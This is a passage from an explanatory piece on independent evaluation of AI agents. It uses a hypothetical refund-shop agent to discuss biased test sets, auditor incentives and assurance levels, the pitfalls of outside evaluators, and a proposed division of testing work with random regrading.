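| Apollo Research | The evaluator, who tests the developer's claims | The developer may claim too little |
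| METR at Anthropic | METR, which judged internal evidence | Readers can't see most of the best evidence |

The difference between "confirmation" and "robustness" matters most for a biased test set. If an outsider reran the refund shop's test on its 880 cleaned requests, the agent would score about 86.4% again, and the outsider could honestly confirm the result. An outsider who drew new requests from the full log would get about 80%. The Forum includes a review of test design under confirmation, and reviewers could notice that garbled messages were missing, but only if they saw the removed requests or at least knew they existed.

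Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the ones a company has picked. They list cherry-picked results among the faults an AAL-2 audit can detect, but not among those for AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice. If that is right, today's audits offer little protection against the problem in the refund shop.

On payment, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an official body to check the auditors themselves, much like the repeat visits in Gujarat. Only AAL-4, the highest level, includes several independently selected audit teams, and they thought it might become feasible in late 2027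 with enough investment. But assigning an evaluator by lot needs none of AAL-4's advanced technology, so companies could adopt it much sooner.

Under the network's advice, the evaluator chooses the benchmark instead of the builder. The network advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, then survey the available public tests and inspect the questions by hand where possible. Defining the purpose first is sensible because it leaves the evaluator less room to choose a test for the result it would give. But the advice does not cover how to build a new test, and an evaluator hired by the refund shop would probably find no public test that matches the shop's policy and customers.

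The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning. An evaluator could read every internal message at the refund shop and interview every engineer, and still have only the shop's own 86.4% to report. The evaluator can learn the agent's real success rate only by using that access to get the complete list of requests and draw a sample from it.

### What builders know that outsiders don't

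Builders have good reasons to want a say in the test. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment can supplement internal work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them. It adds that outsiders' methods vary in quality, and that few people have both testing skill and knowledge of a specialised field. The Forum represents companies that would prefer to keep control, but these points are plausible.

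An outside evaluator can easily test the wrong mix of requests. Suppose an evaluator worries about fraud and fills half the test with attempts to cheat the shop, though these make up only 2% of real requests. An agent that passes 90% of honest requests and 50% of fraudulent ones would score 70% on this test but pass about 89% of real requests. The shop would reject a good agent unless someone who knew the traffic figures reweighted the score.

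Outsiders may also misunderstand what counts as success. The shop's rule might be to replace a broken kettle without asking for it back, because return postage costs more than the kettle. An evaluator who didn't know this would mark the agent wrong for following the rule. Set-up also matters, and may explain part of PINSPlus's poor result on the other team's test.

Replacing the builder's choices with an outsider's doesn't guarantee a fair result, because evaluators have interests of their own. An evaluator whose reputation depends on finding faults may write unusually hard cases, and one that sells a testing product may favour tasks the product can score automatically. The network warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

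### Dividing the work

The shop can keep control of the parts of the test that need its knowledge and give up control of the final choice of cases:

1. The shop describes the agent's job, supplies its refund policy and lists the kinds of request that are rare but costly. It gives the evaluator the complete list of past requests, including telephone complaints stored in another system.
2. The evaluator draws a small practice set, which the shop uses to fix faults in the set-up. These cases don't count towards the score.
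3. The shop freezes the agent. The evaluator then draws the real cases at random and writes some extra ones for rare dangers, with a separate score.
4. Support staff who know the policy write the success criteria before anyone has seen the agent's answers. They can object to a case in writing under rules agreed earlier, and the evaluator decides.
5. The evaluator runs the agent and grades it. A second evaluator, whom neither the shop nor the first evaluator chooses, grades a random fifth of the answers again.

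The shop's staff see the real cases in the fourth step, so the evaluator would have to draw a new secret set for the next version of the agent. This costs more than keeping one hidden set for years, but it also keeps the test up to date with what customers ask. To protect customers' privacy, the evaluator can do all of this on the shop's own computers.

Regrading a fifth of the answers is often enough to catch a lenient evaluator. Suppose the first evaluator wrongly passes ten of 200 cases, which adds five points to the score. A second evaluator who regrades 40 of the 200 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. With only three wrongful passes the chance is 49%, so a slightly lenient evaluator could go undetected in one approval but would probably be caught over many. As in Gujarat, the first evaluator should know that the second check will happen but not which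 cases it will cover.

The evaluator's fee should be the same whether the agent passes or fails, and high enough to cover the work. In Gujarat, some auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements, a sign that they weren't taking them. If an evaluator offers to grade 200 conversations for less than it costs to read them, the shop should ask how it can charge so little.

A single shop can't copy the common pool or the random assignment. An insurer, a trade association or a payment company that deals with hundreds of shops could do both by collecting a fee from each shop and assigning evaluators by lot. Until one does, the shop could have its finance department, rather than the team that built the agent, choose the evaluator. It could also hire the evaluator for several approvals at once, so that the evaluator doesn't risk losing the next job by failing the agent.
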